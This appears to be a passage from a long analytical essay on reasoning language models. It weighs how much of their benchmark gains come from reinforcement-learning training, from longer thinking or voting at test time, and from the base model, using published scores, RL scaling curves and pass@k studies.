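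Access to the problems was at least not necessary for scores like o1's and o3's. Epoch AI tested two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025, which scored 10% and 11%, although Epoch AI could not share the private problems with Google without OpenAI's written permission. The version that scored 10% might have done slightly better without technical failures, which kept it from completing 21 of the 290 problems. Epoch AI marked those 21 as wrong.

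## How much of the gain comes from thinking longer?

Most of the gain depends on longer thinking, but longer thinking helps little without the training. DeepSeek reports that the same network, one of its 2026 models, scored 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam when it thought at length and 7.7% with its thinking mode off. GPT-4o, by contrast, improved only slightly on competition mathematics when it had 64 attempts at each problem instead of one. The share of the gain attributed to training or to longer thinking therefore depends on which is added first.

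### How much more reasoning models write

*DeepSeek-R1* reports token counts for 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens, about a twelfth as many. However, the two models have different bases. V3, which shares R1's base, was trained on a reasoning model's solutions and may well have written more than GPT-4o, so the ratio of twelve is only a rough guide to the difference within a same-base pair.

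R1 also uses more tokens on harder problems. It used fewer than 100 for a sum like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. On FrontierMath, where nearly every problem is hard, a reasoning model could use more than twelve times as many tokens as a chat model.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues told every model to write an explanation before its answer, so GPT-4o also wrote out some reasoning, but the reasoning models wrote far more. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they sorted the reasoning models' answers by length into bins, each covering lengths twice those of the bin before. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling, up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tokens, and then fell. They concluded that a larger token budget is not always better.

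The fall is weak evidence that thinking for too long does harm, because the bins contain different questions. If other reasoning models resemble R1 in writing most on the questions that are hardest for them, their longest answers would be wrong more often even if every extra token helped. The rise may also reflect differences between questions, since many short answers may be to questions about obscure facts, where thinking longer helps little if the model can't recall the answer. To measure the effect of length, a tester has to vary it on the same questions.

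### Giving the chat model more compute

If reasoning models were better only because they use more computation, a chat model given the same amount should catch up. The usual way to match the computation is majority voting, in which the chat model answers a question many times independently and submits its most common answer.

DeepSeek tried this with GPT-4o. On the 2024 competition problems, a vote among 16 answers hardly raised its score. Sixteen answers of average length come to about 11,400 tokens, which is more than R1 used. DeepSeek also reports votes among 64 answers on the 2024 AIME:

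| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% |
| 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on R1's answers | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

On this 30-problem contest, GPT-4o gained about one problem from 63 extra attempts, while the small Qwen model gained about eight. Voting evidently helps some models much more than others, and GPT-4o may be an unusually poor case.

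DeepSeek doesn't report a score for V3 when it votes over 64 answers, but its other results allow a guess. Four models that scored between 47% and 56% with one answer gained between 10 and 30 points from voting. If V3 had gained as much, it would have risen from 39.2% to somewhere between 49% and 69%, and the lead R1 has with one answer would have shrunk from 40.6 points to between 11 and 31. The four models had all been trained to reason, so V3 might have gained less.

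### Why votes are a weak substitute for a long chain

Voting picks the answer that a model gives most often, so it helps only if that answer is right. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 20% of attempts, and we take a vote over 64 attempts. On the first problem, no single wrong answer appears in more than 2% of attempts, so the right answer wins nearly every vote. On the second, the model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Voting then lowers the model's chance of being right from 20% to about 13%.

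*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if any wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the accuracy of voting approaches zero as the number of votes grows. The paper offers this as an explanation for falls in accuracy on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that accuracy on a whole benchmark levels off at a limit set by the model's answer probabilities. This limit is roughly the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right.

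Voting over many attempts would probably give GPT-4o very little of the gain on either hard benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath. The filter on Humanity's Last Exam removed most of the questions where GPT-4o's most common answer was right, so voting might lower its score there. GPT-4o solved almost no FrontierMath problems, and voting can't select a correct answer that none of the attempts contain.

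According to DeepSeek, voting fails because the attempts don't build on one another. The invented 25-step problem from the FrontierMath comparison shows how much this can matter. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem 7.2% of the time. Suppose it writes twice as much, checking each step and repairing half of its errors. Each step is then 95% reliable, and the chance of success rises to 27.7%. If the model instead spends the extra tokens on a second independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt is right is about 14%, and when the two disagree, voting provides no way to choose between them.

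The calculation assumes that the model can recognise its own errors. If it cannot, checking does not help, however much the model writes.

### Other ways to spend the same budget

Extra computation has uses besides voting. A model can extend a single chain of reasoning, or a program can search among unfinished solutions and drop the unpromising ones (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). A second model can also score many finished answers, so that either the best one is submitted (best-of-N) or the better ones count for more in a vote.

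*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that plain voting beat best-of-N, repeated revision and a method that merges several models' drafts on MATH, AIME and GPQA, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. However, the most compute-intensive methods were run only once, so their scores are less reliable. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) found that voting improved smoothly with a larger budget, while debate between several copies of a model eventually stopped improving.

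Weighted voting looks more promising. *Inference Scaling Laws* found that it consistently beat plain voting, and showed that its limit is higher whenever the scoring model scores correct solutions higher on average. The papers may disagree about scoring models because the models they used differed in quality. A scorer that can judge high-school algebra might be useless on a research problem.

DeepSeek's result therefore shows that GPT-4o could not catch up on contest problems by plain voting, but leaves open whether it could have done so with a good scorer and a search. No published results appear to test whether either approach would help GPT-4o on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam if it used as many tokens as a reasoning model. The gains would have to be very large to matter, since GPT-4o scored close to zero on both.

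### One network with thinking on and off

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI used it to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer thinking. Epoch AI treated the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 with thinking off as the effect of reasoning training, and the further gain from turning thinking on as the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally to the total gain.

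Epoch AI measured the contributions as compute-equivalent gains, meaning the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to raise the score as much. These factors multiply, so if two steps contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each would have a factor of about 3.2. The two steps could still add quite different numbers of percentage points to the score.

The step credited to training also made answers longer. Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with thinking off, and turning thinking on multiplied the count by another 10 to 20. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that every doubling of length adds the same gain. Turning thinking on doubled the length 3.3 to 4.3 times and produced half of the total gain. The earlier step doubled it 1 to 1.6 times, which would account for 12% to 24% of the total gain. That would leave about 26% to 38% for training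 instead of half.

Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added, because Anthropic describes 3.7 without extended thinking only as an "upgraded version" of 3.5. If the upgrade also included more pretraining or better chat data, the effect of reasoning training is smaller than estimated. The gain from turning on extended thinking in 3.7 doesn't depend on this assumption.

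DeepSeek's V4 models, released in 2026, allow a larger comparison of this kind that includes Humanity's Last Exam. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V4-Flash has 13 billion. Each has a non-thinking mode and two levels of thinking, high and maximum.

| Benchmark | Flash off | Flash high | Flash max | Pro off | Pro high | Pro max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.1% | 29.4% | 34.8% | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
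| Apex (very hard contest problems) | 1.0% | 19.1% | 33.0% | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (a school contest) | 40.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 23.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, high thinking added 26.8 points to V4-Pro's score and maximum thinking added another 3.2. The low scores with thinking off suggest that memorisation explains little of this gain. V4's developers could have trained on the exam's questions, since it had been public for more than a year, but a model that had memorised the answers would hardly need a long chain of thought to produce them.

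Long thinking also does not seem to hurt performance on this exam. Both models scored higher at maximum effort than at high effort, and this time the questions were the same. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the next version, whose accuracy and output length both rise steadily with its effort setting.

Thinking mattered much less for software repair, probably because a model working on SWE-bench acts in many turns and can see its test results. Even with thinking off, it therefore writes a good deal and can correct itself.

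The two V4 models differ greatly in size, yet they scored about the same on Humanity's Last Exam with thinking off. At high effort, the larger model led by 5.1 points. The value of longer thinking may depend on the base model, so we can't use V4's 30-point gain to estimate how much o1 gained from thinking longer.

Nobody seems to have published FrontierMath scores with thinking both on and off. Apex is the nearest substitute in the table, because both models solved almost nothing on it with thinking off, just as GPT-4o solved almost nothing on FrontierMath. Thinking raised their Apex scores to between 33% and 38%.

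### Splitting the gain

Separating the effect of reasoning training from the effect of answer length requires four scores, and V4-Pro provides two of them. With reasoning training (P₁), it scores 7.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with short answers (T₀) and 37.7% with long ones (T₁). The other two scores would have to come from a V4-Pro with ordinary chat training, which DeepSeek has not released.

Two scores are still enough for a bound. Suppose we add training first and length second. The missing chat model cannot score below zero, so training adds at most 7.7 points. Length adds 30.0 points out of a total of at most 37.7, and its share is at least

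(37.7 − 7.7) / 37.7 = 80%

The same calculation gives 77% for V4-Flash. On this exam and in this order, longer thinking accounts for most of the gain, whatever the chat model would have scored.

Adding length first could reverse the result. That calculation needs the score of a chat model with a large budget, for which GPT-4o's vote on the 2024 AIME is a rough stand-in:

| | Short answers | More test-time compute |
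|---|---|---|
| Chat training (GPT-4o) | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 votes) |
| Reasoning training (o1) | x | 79.2% |

Here x is the score that o1 would get if it answered as briefly as GPT-4o. Its true value is unknown. V4-Pro's 31.7% on HMMT with thinking off can serve as an illustration, though it is probably too high, since V4-Pro is a much later model. With x at 31.7%, the gap of 69.9 points divides as follows:

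| Order | Credit to training | Credit to test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training first | 22.4 points | 47.5 points |
| Compute first | 65.8 points | 4.1 points |

Test-time compute accounts for 68% of the gain in one order and 6% in the other. As in the invented example at the start, most of the gap (43.4 points here) appears only when the model has both. A lower x would make this joint part larger. Averaging the two orders gives compute 37%, but this is only a convention for sharing credit.

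The split between compute and training also depends on how well the chat model uses its token budget. The 4.1 points measure only GPT-4o's gain from plain voting, and other uses of the same tokens might help it more. If weighted voting or search had raised GPT-4o to 30%, for example, compute would account for 20.7 points when added first, and training for 49.2.

### Does thinking mode work only because of the training?

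Length alone may not explain the gap between thinking off and on, because the model also had to learn to use the extra length, as V4 clearly did. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the different modes. The reinforcement learning for each mode had its own context limit and its own length penalty, which reduces the reward for long answers. DeepSeek then trained a single final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the final model had written. Maximum effort also adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to be thorough and test its logic.

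Switching modes therefore changes the model's trained behaviour as well as the number of tokens. If DeepSeek's training pushed the non-thinking mode towards brevity, that mode may score lower than the same network would with a few hundred more tokens of working. In that case, part of the 80% share attributed to length comes from how DeepSeek trained the short answers.

DeepSeek's early experiments also support the objection. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose. When DeepSeek tried the same method on two much smaller models, their answers also grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve.

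V4-Pro scored only 7.7% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could not think at length, so reasoning training did little for it under that condition. Crediting the whole gain to training would be as misleading as crediting it all to longer thinking.

The better order of subtraction depends on the decision. Someone who already has V4-Pro and must decide whether to pay for long answers needs to know the gap between its scores with thinking off and on. A company that has only a chat model needs to know how much the training would add at a given budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies* recommends this kind of comparison, arguing that a reasoning method is effective only if it beats a baseline with the same budget. On the AIME, voting among 64 GPT-4o answers probably used more tokens than a single o1 answer, yet o1 scored 66 points higher, so its advantage on contest mathematics comes from much more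 than a larger budget.

V3 and R1 would allow a cleaner test on Humanity's Last Exam. Both models are open and the questions are public, so anyone could sample answers from V3 until it had used as many tokens as R1, take the most common answer to each question, and compare the two models' scores.

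## Is more reinforcement learning on the same base a change of method or of scale?

More reinforcement learning on the same base is mainly a change of scale, though developers rarely change scale alone. A company that gives a base model reasoning training for the first time is adopting a new method. If it then uses ten times as much compute for the same kind of training, it is scaling that method up. Two models with the same base can therefore still differ in scale, because sharing a base fixes only pretraining compute. OpenAI seems mostly to have scaled up between o1 and o3. DeepSeek changed both its algorithms and its compute budget when it updated R1 in May 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI turned its chat model Kimi K2 into the reasoning model K2 Thinking, but its announcement gives no figure for RL compute.

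### A curve and a point on the curve

Experiments on reinforcement learning suggest a way to separate method from scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how a model's success on held-out problems rises during training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^k)

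Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. M is the compute needed to make half the gain from R₀ to A, and k sets how steeply the curve climbs. With the base model and training problems fixed, adding compute moves a model along its curve, while a better method gives it a different curve.

Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling of a model with 8 billion parameters from 52% to 61%. Another change, which cut the time processors spent waiting for one another, left the ceiling about the same but let the model approach it with less compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that a recipe that looks better when compute is limited can be worse when much more is used.

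When a developer changes both the recipe and the budget, the gain is hard to divide between them. For example, an invented recipe that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with k = 1 and M = 1,000 GPU-hours, scores 40.0% after 1,000 hours and 56.4% after 10,000. An otherwise identical recipe with a ceiling of 70% would score 45.0% and 65.5%. A company that switches to the better recipe and goes from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours gains 25.5 points. Scale accounts for 16.4 of those points if we count the larger budget first, and 20.5 if we count the better recipe first.

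*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, updating the network and evaluating the rewards. A tenfold increase in compute could therefore mean more attempts at each problem, a longer run or a judge that uses more compute, and these may not have the same effect.

### From o1 to o3

When OpenAI launched o3, four months after o1, it showed a graph of AIME scores against training compute. The final o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI takes the compute on the graph to be RL compute. The earliest version of o1 shown used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

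On this contest, the step from o1 to o3 looks like a change of scale. The o3 scores roughly continued the trend for o1, whereas a much better recipe should have lifted them above it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the graph as a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase.

The graph does not show whether OpenAI also changed the training problems, and the released o3 may have had a newer base. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, are more confident about the base. They write that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL compute alone drove 18 months of gains. They do not give their evidence for the shared base, and their explanation of the gains leaves out the effect of letting models think longer.

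### Ord's exchange rate

Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show AIME scores on a logarithmic scale of compute, and both cover a range of about a hundredfold:

| What grows 100-fold | AIME score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute | about 20% to 80% | 30 points |
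| RL compute | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |

The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. A gain that takes a 100-fold increase on the steeper line takes roughly a 10,000-fold increase on the RL line.

Small changes in the slope change the answer considerably because the slope determines an exponent. With the unrounded slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a climb from 20% to 80% takes 60/16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. The slope of 15.5 from the o3 graph gives a factor of about 7,400, so "thousands" is a safer estimate than 10,000.

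Ord checks the ratio against OpenAI's charts of score by number of tokens. With ten times the RL compute, o3 matched o1 while using about a third as many tokens. This fits the rule, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. That supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, which Ord is guessing.

The RL line may be shallower because attempts grow longer as training proceeds, as they did for R1-Zero. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, their slope against the logarithm of compute would then be half what it would be if attempts stayed the same length.

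### Replies and further experiments

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that extra test-time compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs. But it advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord had partly dealt with the missing numbers by finding a version of the o1 charts that gives relative compute.

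Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can make the RL line steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's GRPO. If the same improvement applied to Ord's line, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more. These experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute at the time of o1, when RL was a small part of the total cost.

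The cost of reaching a given score with test-time compute is also falling. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates that this made the result roughly three times cheaper, after accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token. Long answers may therefore be expensive for only a year or two.

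Later experiments support a straight-line relationship between scores and the logarithm of RL training, over a limited range. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to solve chess puzzles and found that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount to the score until scores level off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success on training problems rose in a similar straight line with the logarithm of RL steps, and that success on unseen problems rose smoothly. Meta also penalised long thinking. At one stage of training, this led Muse Spark to solve problems with far fewer tokens, so more reinforcement learning doesn't always mean longer answers.

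A straight line and an S-shaped curve can look almost the same until training goes further. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and then continued to step 350. The run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming problems levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions held up well on mathematics tests but less well on coding and planning.

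Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on almost twice the original compute, and Khatri and colleagues tested theirs on about twice, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Neither result is strong evidence about a further 10,000-fold increase in compute. Ord's ratio is a reasonable description of OpenAI's models on the AIME up to o3. Applying it to a test as broad as Humanity's Last Exam is much more speculative.

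### Later steps on Humanity's Last Exam

Three companies have released successive models that may share a base. OpenAI's scores are for the full exam and the others are for text-only questions:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| R1 (January 2025) | 8.5% | – |
| R1 (May 2025) | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 7.9% | 21.7% |
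| Kimi K2 Thinking (late 2025) | 23.9% | 44.9% |

If Kourabi and Patel are right about the base, OpenAI gained 5.3 points when it introduced reasoning training and another 16.8 between o1 and GPT-5. Most of the improvement on this exam would then have come after OpenAI had introduced the method. The filter probably exaggerates the difference between the two gains, because it lowered o1's score more than GPT-5's.

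### The R1 update

DeepSeek kept the V3 base for its May 2025 update and substantially increased post-training compute, according to Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*. But DeepSeek's model card, which FriendliAI reproduces, also credits "algorithmic optimization mechanisms" for the improvement. The card doesn't describe these mechanisms or give the size of the compute increase. The update therefore changed both method and scale, by unknown amounts.

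The new R1 also uses more test-time compute. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that the model's average answer on the 2025 AIME grew from 12,000 tokens to 23,000, while its score rose from 70% to 87.5%. If scores rose with test-time compute along the same slope as in OpenAI's o1 chart, the longer answers would account for about 8.5 points, roughly half of the gain. The estimate is rough because the slope comes from another model and should flatten as scores approach 100%.

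On Humanity's Last Exam, the update added 9.2 points. The original R1 would have led V3 by 3.0 to 4.7 points if V3 had scored like other chat models of its time, so the update's gain was two to three times as large. The questions had become public by then, so some may have entered the new training data. But scores also rose on other tests, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The Decoder reports a rise from 41.7% to 79.4% on the 2025 HMMT, a school mathematics contest, and from 71.5% to 81.0% on GPQA Diamond. SimpleQA, the test of factual recall, was the only test in DeepSeek's published results where the score did not improve.

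Chai, Tang and colleagues (2025) report the 21.1% with tools in *SciMaster*. They let the updated R1 run Python code and search the web. They then had copies of the model write five solutions, criticise them, rewrite them and choose one, which raised the score to 32.1%. With its weights unchanged, the updated model thus gained 14.4 points from tools and extra test-time compute, more than DeepSeek had gained by retraining R1.

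### Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI's pair resembles GPT-4o and o1 more than o1 and o3, because it consists of an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, a copy of the model's documentation, names Kimi-K2-Base as the base and lists the training data as undisclosed. It describes training the model to alternate between reasoning and using tools over hundreds of steps. Moonshot AI also trained K2 Thinking to work with its parameters stored at low precision, so it runs faster.

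K2 Thinking leads K2 by 16.0 points on the exam without tools, about three times o1's lead over GPT-4o. Both gaps are between a chat model and a reasoning model, so a label such as "first use of reasoning training" is a poor guide to how much of that training a model received. By late 2025, developers had better recipes, more training problems and a reason to spend more. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to commercial training environments, simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, contributed greatly to K2 Thinking. The exam's makers also filtered their questions against GPT-4o and o1 but not against either Kimi model.

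With tools, the lead grows to 23.2 points, though much of this could come from test-time compute. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model could write up to 96,000 tokens of thinking without tools, while with search, browsing and code it could take 120 steps of up to 48,000 tokens each, or about 5.8 million in all. A "heavy" mode that combines eight parallel attempts reached 51.0%.

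Web access could also let a model find the answers online. Moonshot AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, during the tests with tools. Without the block, K2 Thinking scored 51.3%, 6.4 points higher than with it. The score without tools avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis came close to it in an independent test, with a result of 22.3%, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

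Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes large-scale joint pretraining on images and text for the next version, Kimi K2.5. The base therefore changed as well, so this version does not add a third step to the same-base comparison.

### Coding models in 2026

The clearest later cases are programming models, whose developers disclosed more about compute but did not publish Humanity's Last Exam scores alongside it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built Composer 1.5 by scaling reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pretrained model behind Composer 1. According to Digital Applied, post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model had. Composer 1.5 also gained the ability to write thinking tokens, so even here more changed than the amount of reinforcement learning.

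Cognition, another coding company, built SWE-1.6 on the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a refined RL recipe and infrastructure that made 100 times more compute available. An early checkpoint scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The paper does not separate the effect of the recipe from that of the compute.

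Cursor's *Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2 and 2.5 share a checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, but lists more training, more complex environments and new learning methods among the changes. Comparing these two models therefore can't separate the effect of method from that of scale either. Developers want the best model they can build, so they have little reason to hold the recipe fixed while they raise the budget.

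### Did RL compute catch up with pretraining?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every three to five months. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10²³ operations, about 20% of V3's pretraining, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶. At that rate, RL compute would close this gap, a factor of about 170, in 7 to 11 months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow. Epoch AI added that a shortage of suitable problems could stop the growth sooner.

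Estimates of RL compute since then vary widely:

| Model or developer | RL or post-training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% of pretraining | DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | probably under 5% of pretraining | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about equal to pretraining | Ord's reading of an xAI chart |
| Qwen (Alibaba), January 2026 | about 5% of pretraining | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
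| Composer 1.5, early 2026 | more than pretraining | Digital Applied, on Cursor's model |
| An open model family, May 2026 | 17% of total compute | Its developers' GPU-hours |

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) is the source of the figure for the open family. It excludes the compute spent generating training data in advance and predicts that the share for reinforcement learning will rise. xAI seems to have reached parity sooner than Epoch AI expected, but other developers were still far from it in 2026. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it. The forecast correctly said that parity was possible within a year, though it would be wrong as a description of the whole industry.

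The predicted slowdown is harder to check because the leading companies don't publish their RL compute. Scores on both hard benchmarks kept rising quickly through 2026, but the newest models also have better bases, so the rise doesn't show that RL kept its earlier pace. Cursor has turned to pretraining as well, announcing alongside Composer 2.5 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute.

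There is also no reason to expect an equal split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) to be best. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A company could slow the growth of RL compute well before it equaled pretraining compute, because extra compute would help more in pretraining.

Scaling up RL increases total training compute much more once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. Ord supposes that the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raised OpenAI's total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or 9%. Once RL and pretraining compute are equal, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, or 5.5 times. If Composer 1.5 used at least as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and Composer 1 used a twentieth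 as much for post-training as Composer 1.5, then Composer 1.5 took at least 1.9 times as much total training compute as Composer 1, although the two share a base.

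## Does the gain belong to the reinforcement learning or to the base?

The gain depends on both the reinforcement learning and the base, and a single same-base pair cannot show how much it owes to each. Because both models share a base, the base cannot cause the gap between them, but it can affect the gap's size. For example, the training that produced R1 might have added much less to a weaker base than V3-Base.

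Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing new. They think that the base model can already solve the problems, but only once in many attempts, and that training makes these successes common.

### Rare successes

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

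pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises by 59 points, but the model has only become more reliable at solving a problem it could already solve.

Testers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c that are right, and estimate

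pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no right answer. If one of four attempts is right, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Testers then average these estimates over all problems. If they drew only k attempts, each problem would score either 0 or 1, and the average would be much noisier.

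Pass@k is useful here because it shows whether the base model ever produces a correct answer. A high pass@k has little practical value by itself, since a majority vote would miss a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts.

### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 bases with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base with 8 billion. Both versions of each model got the same prompt and made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

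The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given more, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming and visual problems.

In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves each of seven problems in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other three. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 42%, but the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 70%, while the base model's pass@k exceeds 70% once k reaches 24.

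Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

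Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. By then the model had probably seen the same problems too often. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the training set, whereas R1-Zero went through its own 1.6 times, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The drop in pass@256 may therefore be weak evidence about R1-Zero. The early gain in pass@1, with no rise in pass@256, is better evidence that training mostly makes rare successes common.

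Lists of solved problems support the same view. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base had also solved. In a sample of 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. With each of the six algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems was more than 40 points below that bound, as measured by the base's pass@256. A company could therefore report a very large gain within a same-base pair even if the trained model could not solve any problem that was beyond the base.

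### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. This is a serious problem on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as right only if its chain of thought was right too. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, an openly published recipe for reinforcement learning. By the ordinary measure, the base caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to k = 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025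 contest, which took place after the base's training data ended.

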